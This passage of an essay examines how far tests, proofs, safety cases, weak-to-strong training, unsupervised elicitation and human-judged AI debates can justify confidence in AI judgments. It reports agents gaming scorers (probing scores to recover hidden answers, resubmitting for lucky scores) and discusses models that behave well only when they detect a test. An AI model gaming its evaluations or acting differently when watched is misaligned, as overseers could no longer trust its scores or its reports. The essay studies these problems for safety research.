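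In one fairly plausible case, the expert puts the chance of a wrong specification at 35% and the chance of a faulty oracle at 50%. Either 4,602 tests without a failure or a successful proof alone would leave about 12% doubt about the claim. Both together would leave 4.5%.

That case favors the two-legged argument because the expert sees only a 10% chance that both the specification and the oracle are wrong. If the two faults were independent, the chance would be 17.5%, and the combined doubt would be 6.9% by Littlewood and Wright's formula. In another of their cases, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if the faults were independent. Testing alone then leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

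In a third case, adding a successful proof makes the expert less confident:

| Confidence in the claim | Without a proof | With a successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| After 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Either result is good news when it arrives alone. But an expert who has seen the tests becomes less confident on learning that the proof succeeded, and the doubt rises from 0.04% to 3.3%. It happens like this:

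1. At the start, the expert is almost certain that the specification is right, with only a 0.03% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, the oracle is very probably faulty too.
2. The expert also thinks that fewer than 1% of systems built to a correct specification are completely free of faults. A proof against a correct specification will therefore nearly always fail.
3. A proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, by assumption. Success is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong.
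4. When the proof succeeds, the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03% to almost 4%.
5. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably faulty as well, and a faulty oracle would have passed all 10,006 tests whatever the system did. The tests no longer offer much reassurance in exactly the case that now worries the expert.

Without the tests, the proof raises confidence because it removes most of the expert's initial 20% doubt about the system. After the tests, very little doubt remains, so the new worry about the specification outweighs the proof's benefit.

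Testing can have this effect without any second leg. In another example, the expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim but expects even a system built to a correct specification to fail about once in 2,500 uses, or about seven times in 17,921 tests. When the tests show no failures, the chance that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the claim falls to 67%.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in these examples look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts ever hold such beliefs. They also searched for a case in which failure-free tests lower confidence after a successful proof, but didn't find one. Although their examples don't show that extra evidence is usually harmful, they do show that people should ask what else would have produced two supporting results before assuming that two are better than one. If an AI system gets a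 perfect score on a test that its evaluators expected to be hard, they should check the marking before they trust the score.

### Errors that AI systems share

Using one language model to check another's work is an inexpensive way to add another line of evidence, but it helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

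*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, but if the trend has continued, the newer models are worse at catching each other's mistakes than their accuracy suggests.

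Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they make their mistakes independently and choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 7.9% of the time. To measure this overlap, researchers need questions with known answers. For unverifiable judgments, they have to assume that the overlap is about the same, which could be false.

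A model that can detect tests creates a worse problem. Honesty tests, attempts to provoke harmful answers and trials in simulated workplaces look like separate lines of evidence, but all of them observe the model's behaviour. If the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, every test will suggest it is safe, and none will be evidence of how it behaves in use. Developers who combine results into a safety assessment should recognise that the behavioural tests all assume the model behaves the same way in use, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption.

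### The chance that the argument is wrong

Doubt about assumptions matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) discuss this in *Probing the Improbable*, taking as their main example the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, and physicists produced arguments that the chance was negligible. But such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability must also include the possibility that the argument has a flaw:

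P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the risk is estimated at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the estimate contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk might be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw would then add one in a million to the overall risk, a thousand times the original estimate. Refining the argument until the estimate falls to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

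The flaw may lie in the theory, in how people applied it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Experts make such mistakes even in dangerous work. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had predicted. They had wrongly expected one form of lithium in the bomb to contribute almost nothing.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If an engineer makes a mistake in the calculations for an ordinary bridge, the bridge will probably stand anyway, because engineers have built many like it and allow a margin for error. In such cases the second term is small. Its size depends on how much reason people would have to believe the claim without the argument, and for a new kind of AI system they may have very little. Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula is the most pessimistic version because it treats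 the claim as certainly false whenever the assumptions are false.

This limits how much confidence one argument can justify. If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as the AI could do good, people need to be 99.9999% sure that the AI is trustworthy. Suppose that without the argument they would see a 10% chance that it isn't. Even if the argument would be conclusive when sound, the chance that it is flawed must be below 1 in 100,000. It is hard to see how anyone could show that for an argument about a language model. A second argument with different assumptions would help more than refining the first. Estimates of the risk from the fallback need the same correction and may be just as fragile.

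### Putting a number on a whole case

Engineers often set out their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee observed that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions, and later extended this requirement to offshore oil and the railways.

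A safety case for a complex system may contain hundreds of claims, and somebody has to decide whether they add up to enough. *Assurance 2.0* is a method for doing this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge a case in four ways:

- Logic. If all the supporting claims in a step are true, the conclusion must be true as well. An argument that engineers have dealt with each hazard on a list therefore also needs a claim that the list is complete.
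- Probability. Assessors estimate how likely each piece of evidence makes the claim it supports, and combine the estimates.
- Defeaters. Critics look for specific reasons why a step might fail, called *defeaters*, and the developers have to answer each one or change the system.
- Residual risks. Some doubts will remain, and these must be small both individually and in total.

The aim is a case so thoroughly examined that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why different kinds of evidence are worth more than repetition. If *C* is a claim, *E*₁ the evidence so far and *E*₂ a new result, then

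P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

The new result raises confidence most when it would be likely if the claim were true but unlikely given only the earlier evidence. After ten favourable studies that share an assumption, another favourable study of the same kind is almost certain whether or not the system is safe. The right-hand side is therefore close to 1, and confidence barely changes.

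One simple way to combine probabilities is to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims, and another is to add up the doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both on part of a case that an advanced AI model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part claimed that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and it had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, they would have to be about 99.3% confident in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. To be 99% confident, they would need about 99.86% for each. They thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach, and this claim was only a small part of the full case.

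Barrett and colleagues also ran into a circular problem. The developer would monitor for new attacks because nobody can predict what they will be like, but estimating how likely the monitoring is to miss one requires that prediction. To get probabilities that others can reproduce, Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models instead of experts in the Delphi method, in which participants make separate estimates and revise them after seeing each other's. This would make the process easier to repeat, but models that share the same errors could converge on a wrong figure every time.

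Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their original methods for general use. Adding a supporting claim could only lower the calculated confidence, so confidence in the top claim of a large case was always very low, and removing a piece of evidence could raise it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the calculation depends on how the supporting claims are related. The original methods are still appropriate when every step in a chain has to work, as in the seven-day claim. When the claims cover separate hazards, assessors average the confidence in each claim, weighting it by that hazard's share of the risk.

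When two kinds of evidence independently support the same claim, assessors multiply the doubts. If testing leaves 5% doubt and an automated analysis of the code leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. If the evidence may not be independent, the combined confidence can vary widely. Two kinds of evidence that each give 49% confidence together give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they rule out exactly the same problems, and 98% if they rule out entirely different ones.

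Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by the confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This is too harsh if the only worry is that the evidence might overlap, because the tests would still give 95% even then. Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Assessors who follow the formula mechanically could therefore conclude that good additional evidence had weakened their case. The fall would come only from the method of calculation, unlike the one in Littlewood and Wright's example.

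### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case. The inventors had usually illustrated their technique with an example that gave a sensible answer. After small changes to those examples, nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible answers. Graydon and Holloway had no worked example to reproduce for two of the other three, and the example for the third was unsuitable.

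Some techniques for combining evidence let good evidence about one hazard hide bad evidence about another. In one example, the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of 21 hazards collapsed, but the score for the whole case fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, still high enough to accept it. When Graydon and Holloway counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. A developer could therefore pass or fail depending on how it divided up its list of hazards.

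Another technique gave about 89% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 85% sure that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, the technique still gave 86% confidence. A third technique included a questionnaire item on whether there was information about the staff's competence, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could earn a high score.

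Graydon and Holloway found hardly any evidence that the techniques gave accurate results in practice. One group had tested its technique on 31 master's students, and had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system until there is much stronger evidence for them. They also warned that people can trust a figure more than they should because it is precise. They want researchers to find out whether different assessors get similar results from the same case, whether trivial changes alter the score, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

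Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the earlier techniques were meant to check the logic and measure confidence at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, an argument fails the logical check if a piece of its evidence has collapsed, so assessors never calculate a score for it. In the example with the incomplete list of hazards, their formula gives 76.5% confidence when assessors are 85% sure of the list and 89.9% when they are 99.9% sure, which is much more sensible.

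They also point out that avoiding numbers has its own dangers, though they accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, by contrast, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would perform in the cold.

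This reply deals well with the particular counterexamples, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence of accuracy. The calculation's input probabilities are still expert judgments, and nobody has compared the results with a record of accidents. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values meant little, and that the purpose was to compare arguments and find their weak points. That use is sensible, because developers who learn that most of their remaining doubt comes from one assumption know what to investigate next, even if their estimate of the total doubt is badly wrong. But they would be unwise to treat that estimate as a measurement when deciding whether they have reached a 99% confidence threshold.

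The logical check is also much harder to apply to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby developed the method mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, and they require a nearly complete understanding of the system. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Its developers can still write down their argument and invite criticism, but they can't yet show that each step follows from the last with the certainty Bloomfield and Rushby require before any calculation begins.

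## Experiments that hide the right answer from the overseer

Nobody can yet work out from a language model's construction how reliable its judgments will be, so AI researchers try to measure it. That requires someone to mark the answers, which no one can do for unverifiable judgments. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from the overseer, meaning whoever or whatever supervises the AI. Overseers in these experiments include people with no expertise in the subject, weaker AI models, and training methods that use no answers at all. When the overseer has finished, the researchers use the known answers to count the mistakes.

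Suppose people with no medical training judge 200 scans with an AI's help, and researchers have a biopsy result for each scan. If these people get 90% right, the researchers have measured how well that kind of help works for someone who can't check it. They hope it would work about as well on scans with no biopsy. How useful the results are depends on how much difference it makes that the researchers have the answers in the experiment, when nobody has them in the cases that matter.

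### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used this design to study how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman AI. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, some of which it got wrong.
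2. They trained the large model, the "student", on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (perfectly supervised copy − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitated its supervisor exactly would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

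Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, using answers from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct answers. They think this is possible because a large model can already do such tasks, so it needs the supervisor mainly to indicate which task people want done. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even those that contradicted the supervisor, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

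Students did less well on the other two tasks. In chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of it. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a standard step in training chatbots. None of the improvements Burns and colleagues tried worked on every task.

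Burns and colleagues also found that students could pick up their supervisor's mistakes if training went on too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct answers, so they didn't count this as a legitimate method. They did check their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which nobody could do for questions beyond all human experts. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

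Burns and colleagues name two other reasons their results may be too optimistic. Language models learn from human writing, so a future model may imitate a person's mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 could imitate a small model's. The training data also contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and abilities that no person has ever shown may be harder to bring out.

A related approach gives the model correct answers to easy questions instead of unreliable answers to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), models trained this way often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions, achieving 70% to 100% of the improvement over models with no such training. This share may begin to fall when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones. The study could use only questions that people had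 reliably answered, and its models may have memorised some of the answers.

By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on two small models. The best result recovered 23% of the gap in predicting which chat answers people prefer. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

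The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score for each. Some used the scores to recover the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. On a set of maths problems, agents found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without any supervision. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. The best method also worked on new maths and coding questions. But when Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly. The agents achieved 97% with a constant supply of scores, which would not be available for unverifiable judgments.

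### Training with no answers, or only easy ones

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no correct answers and relies on the idea that true statements fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels in which a model can predict each label from the others. In one experiment, on a task at which models greatly outperform people, five human annotators got only 60% of the answers right, so human labels would have been a poor guide. But the method can find only distinctions that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

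Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. The test questions usually had definite answers, the training examples contained similar numbers of true and false statements, and nothing stood out to the model more than truth. They built tests without these simplifications and ran them on two of Meta's models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

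Some of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried asked the model directly, with or without examples it had labelled itself. Others used a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score for how true a statement is. Researchers can fit a probe without any answers, by looking for a pattern that separates a statement from its denial. They can also fit it on easy statements, in this case about which of two numbers is larger, and hope that it works on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of training and pooling many probes.

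Canavan and colleagues first tested misleading features. The task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. Adding a statement to the question that some character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. They think agreement had a larger effect because it stands out more to the model.

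The researchers found a similar problem in political statements from a fact-checking website. When they asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Only some of the pooled probes avoided this, and those probes did not avoid the problem on comments from a news site. Even when the researchers asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

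When every maths solution in the training set was wrong, two standard types of probe surprised the researchers by doing at least as well as with balanced data, but they did much worse when every solution was correct. Someone training an AI on questions that nobody can answer wouldn't know which situation they were in.

The final test mixed maths solutions with claims about what is politically right, which have no factual answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths when the two kinds of statement had equal weight. An ideal method would get close to 100%, and one equally decisive about maths and politics would get about 50%. None of the methods reached 60%, although some ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than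 80% of the time. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their shorter account from March 2026, adds that one method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. People who used that method to decide which patient should get a kidney could receive a confident answer that reflected only the political slant of the model's training data.

No method was reliable on all three kinds of test. The results may slightly overstate performance, because a probe fitted without answers can't show which end of its scale means "true", and the researchers used the correct answers to decide. On the other hand, they didn't test weak-to-strong methods, they gave the models no chance to reason before answering, and much more capable models are now available. But greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Labels based on political leaning can be just as consistent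 as labels based on truth, so a method that looks for consistency won't necessarily find the truth.

Canavan and colleagues discovered these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that when nobody has those answers, a method could keep failing unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

### People judging debates between AIs

People can also supervise an AI by having another AI argue against it. In *debate*, a proposal from 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

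Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

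| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their mistakes, and the improvements in the last two rows are statistically significant. But guessing would get half the answers right. The percentages for people who judged alone fit a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed, about 46 would have been right, and 53 or more would not have been unusual. Because they started below 50%, they could also have improved by about 9 points by guessing the second time. The result is encouraging but weak evidence that debate leads people to the truth. Even the 65.3% from group voting is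 far below the confidence a grave decision would require.

Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate did better than less confident judges. They were right 75% of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the judges in that analysis. However, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates designed to exploit common biases. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and those who claimed expertise did no better than the others. So confidence may be a useful guide only when neither debater is trying to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

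Results also vary with the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after reading a debate, people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

The stronger AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also more accurate than the people, but reading a debate didn't consistently help AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though this drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already and so had little to gain. Using seven judges instead of three didn't reliably help either, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

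In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. A debater can tell the judge what a hidden text says, but it may not be able to make the judge understand a difficult argument. For questions beyond all human experts, the judge's difficulty in following the argument is likely to matter more than missing information.

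The gap in ability between the overseer and the system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment could have looked up the answers with a little time, and no domain experts had checked the statements, so the experiment is far from a test of superhuman judgment.

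### Fixing the failures that people can score

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing and trying training methods. A separate program scored each newly trained model on three to five tests of the behaviour. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions.

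The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a further test the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, the newly trained models also behaved better in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

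The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents' advantage came partly from being able to try something, see its score and try again, which they can't do if nobody can score the attempts.

The ten problems are also not a representative sample of the ways a model can go wrong. Chen and colleagues chose well-studied problems for which tests already existed or could be put together. They also required each small model to score between 5% and 90% on the tests before training, so that there was something to fix and a way to see it improve. These choices are reasonable for studying whether agents can fix measurable problems, but ten successes out of ten are almost no evidence about problems that nobody has thought to test for. Another version of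 the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, lists unknown and rare failures as a danger of this approach, because agents would have no score to improve.

Researchers can't notice a side effect that they don't test for, and they may miss one if their test is imprecise. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The agents' methods had to pass a check for this, but the check could detect a fall in instruction-following only if it exceeded about 11 to 13 percentage points. An appendix to the study shows that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance. But if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results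 weren't fully independent, because they came from the same test questions, but some real loss seems likely.

A monitoring system also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the tests.

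In the part of the study closest to plans for handing safety research to AI, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the agents only improved the scores. People still had to judge what the scores meant, which is the hard-to-supervise task Bowkis and colleagues describe.

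### Whether the results carry over

A method that does well in all these experiments might have learned to pick out what is true, or it might have learned to pick out what a well-informed person would say. If the answer key comes from human experts, both kinds of method get the same score, so passing more of these tests can't show which kind it is. The two would give different answers only where the experts are wrong or have no answer, which is where people would want to use the method.

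Researchers can avoid this problem by using answers that don't depend on expert opinion. For example, they could ask a model about events that haven't happened yet, or about mathematical conjectures that a computer later settles with a checked proof. Success on these questions would show that a method can go beyond what experts currently know, which is much better evidence than another test on school maths. But these tests still cover only questions that eventually get an answer, and a method could be good at those and bad at judging whether an AI is safe.

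Even with a good answer key, three other things would have to be true:

- The method must still work when people choose and adjust it without the answers. In most of these experiments, the answers helped at some stage, whether in choosing between methods, deciding which end of a probe's scale meant "true", or scoring hundreds of attempts.
- It must still work when the gap between the overseer and the AI is larger than in any experiment. Several studies found that success falls as the gap grows, and nobody knows how far the decline continues.
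- The AI must not be working against the method. Canavan and colleagues left out models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know. A model that could tell hidden answers from missing ones might be honest only when someone was able to check.

Optimists can accept all this and still argue that researchers will learn to predict when a method works. Burns and colleagues ask whether people could estimate a method's error rate without knowing the right answers, or extrapolate it from smaller models to much larger ones. Researchers could run the same experiment with ten different gaps between supervisor and student, predict the result for an eleventh, and check it. If their predictions kept coming true, and they understood why, they would have good reason to trust the next one, just as people trust astronomers' predictions of eclipses far in the future.

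Burns and colleagues also found, encouragingly, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes on the language tasks, even though their training rewarded them for copying. In chess, students recovered more of the gap when the researchers trained a series of models, each a little larger than the last, than when a small model supervised the largest one directly. If each step is small enough to predict, people might be able to supervise much more capable models without ever making a large leap. But the same approach gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences.

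The objection is that nobody can check the prediction that matters. Bowkis and colleagues say that developers who train an AI on easier tasks must predict its behavior on hard-to-supervise ones, because they can't evaluate its performance there directly. Such predictions can be shown to succeed only on questions that someone could answer, so people would still have to assume that they are also accurate on questions that no one can.

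Optimists can rightly reply that every prediction about an untested case needs an assumption like this. But the assumption is easier to accept for eclipses, because astronomers have no reason to think that the planets will start to move differently. With AI, there are reasons to expect a change at the limit of human expertise. Beyond that point, the training data no longer contains examples of people getting the answers right, expert opinion can differ from the truth, and a deceptive model is less likely to be caught. The optimists' programme will be much more convincing if researchers can show that their predictions hold under such changes. For instance, they could remove all examples of expert performance at some task from a model's training data and predict what happens.

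For now, failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. Suppose a method that would work beyond human expertise has a 90% chance of passing a test with hidden answers, and a method that wouldn't work there has a 60% chance, because the test is easier than the real task. If we start out thinking the method has a 50% chance of working beyond human expertise, a pass raises that to only 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. A developer could reasonably reject a method because it labels political opinions as facts. To rely on a method for a grave decision, the developer would need tests that a bad method would nearly always fail. Designing those tests requires knowing how a method could go wrong on questions nobody can answer.

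## Comparisons with the people whom AI would replace

Tests with hidden answers leave developers unsure how well an AI will do on questions whose answers no one can check. But people already answer those questions, and they make mistakes too. The more mistakes they make, the less confidence in the AI is needed to justify using it instead. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how often experts are wrong, mostly on questions whose answers eventually became known.

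### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The judges predicted, for example, how well students would do or which patients would become violent. The formulas used only some of the information the judges had but were more accurate in almost every study.

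Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with experts and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, conclude that the formula almost always does at least as well as the expert. Since formulas are also cheap, this is a good reason to use one where it exists. But in more than half of the studies the formula had no large advantage, so these results don't show that people should accept a serious new risk to replace an expert.

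Experts do badly partly because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own, but it always gave the same answer for the same case.

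Consistency checks work on people as well as on chess engines. Suppose a doctor gives yes-or-no opinions on 100 cases, sees the same cases again a month later, and changes 20 of the answers. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of those 20 cases, so at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are wrong, and more are if the doctor was wrong both times in any other case. Consistency checks can therefore sometimes show that human judgment is poor even when nobody can check the individual judgments. But a more consistent AI isn't necessarily better, because an AI that learned from many doctors' opinions may lose their random errors and keep every error they share.

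### When experience makes people reliable

Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who made remarkably good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain clues to the right answer, and people must have enough practice and good feedback to learn those clues.

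Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and they soon found out which ones had an infection. Stock traders also have plenty of practice, but public information gives them few clues to how a share will do because the price already reflects it. Long-term political forecasting is similar. In a 15-year study, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

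Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and made his intuition seem accurate.

Confidence is no guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when it is weak or repetitive.

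Unverifiable judgments usually fail at least the second condition. Surgeons, for example, rarely learn whether they were right to refuse a kidney. They may even make something like the typhoid doctor's mistake. If surgeons refuse a kidney because others have refused it, the kidney deteriorates during the delay and is discarded, which makes the first refusal look right.

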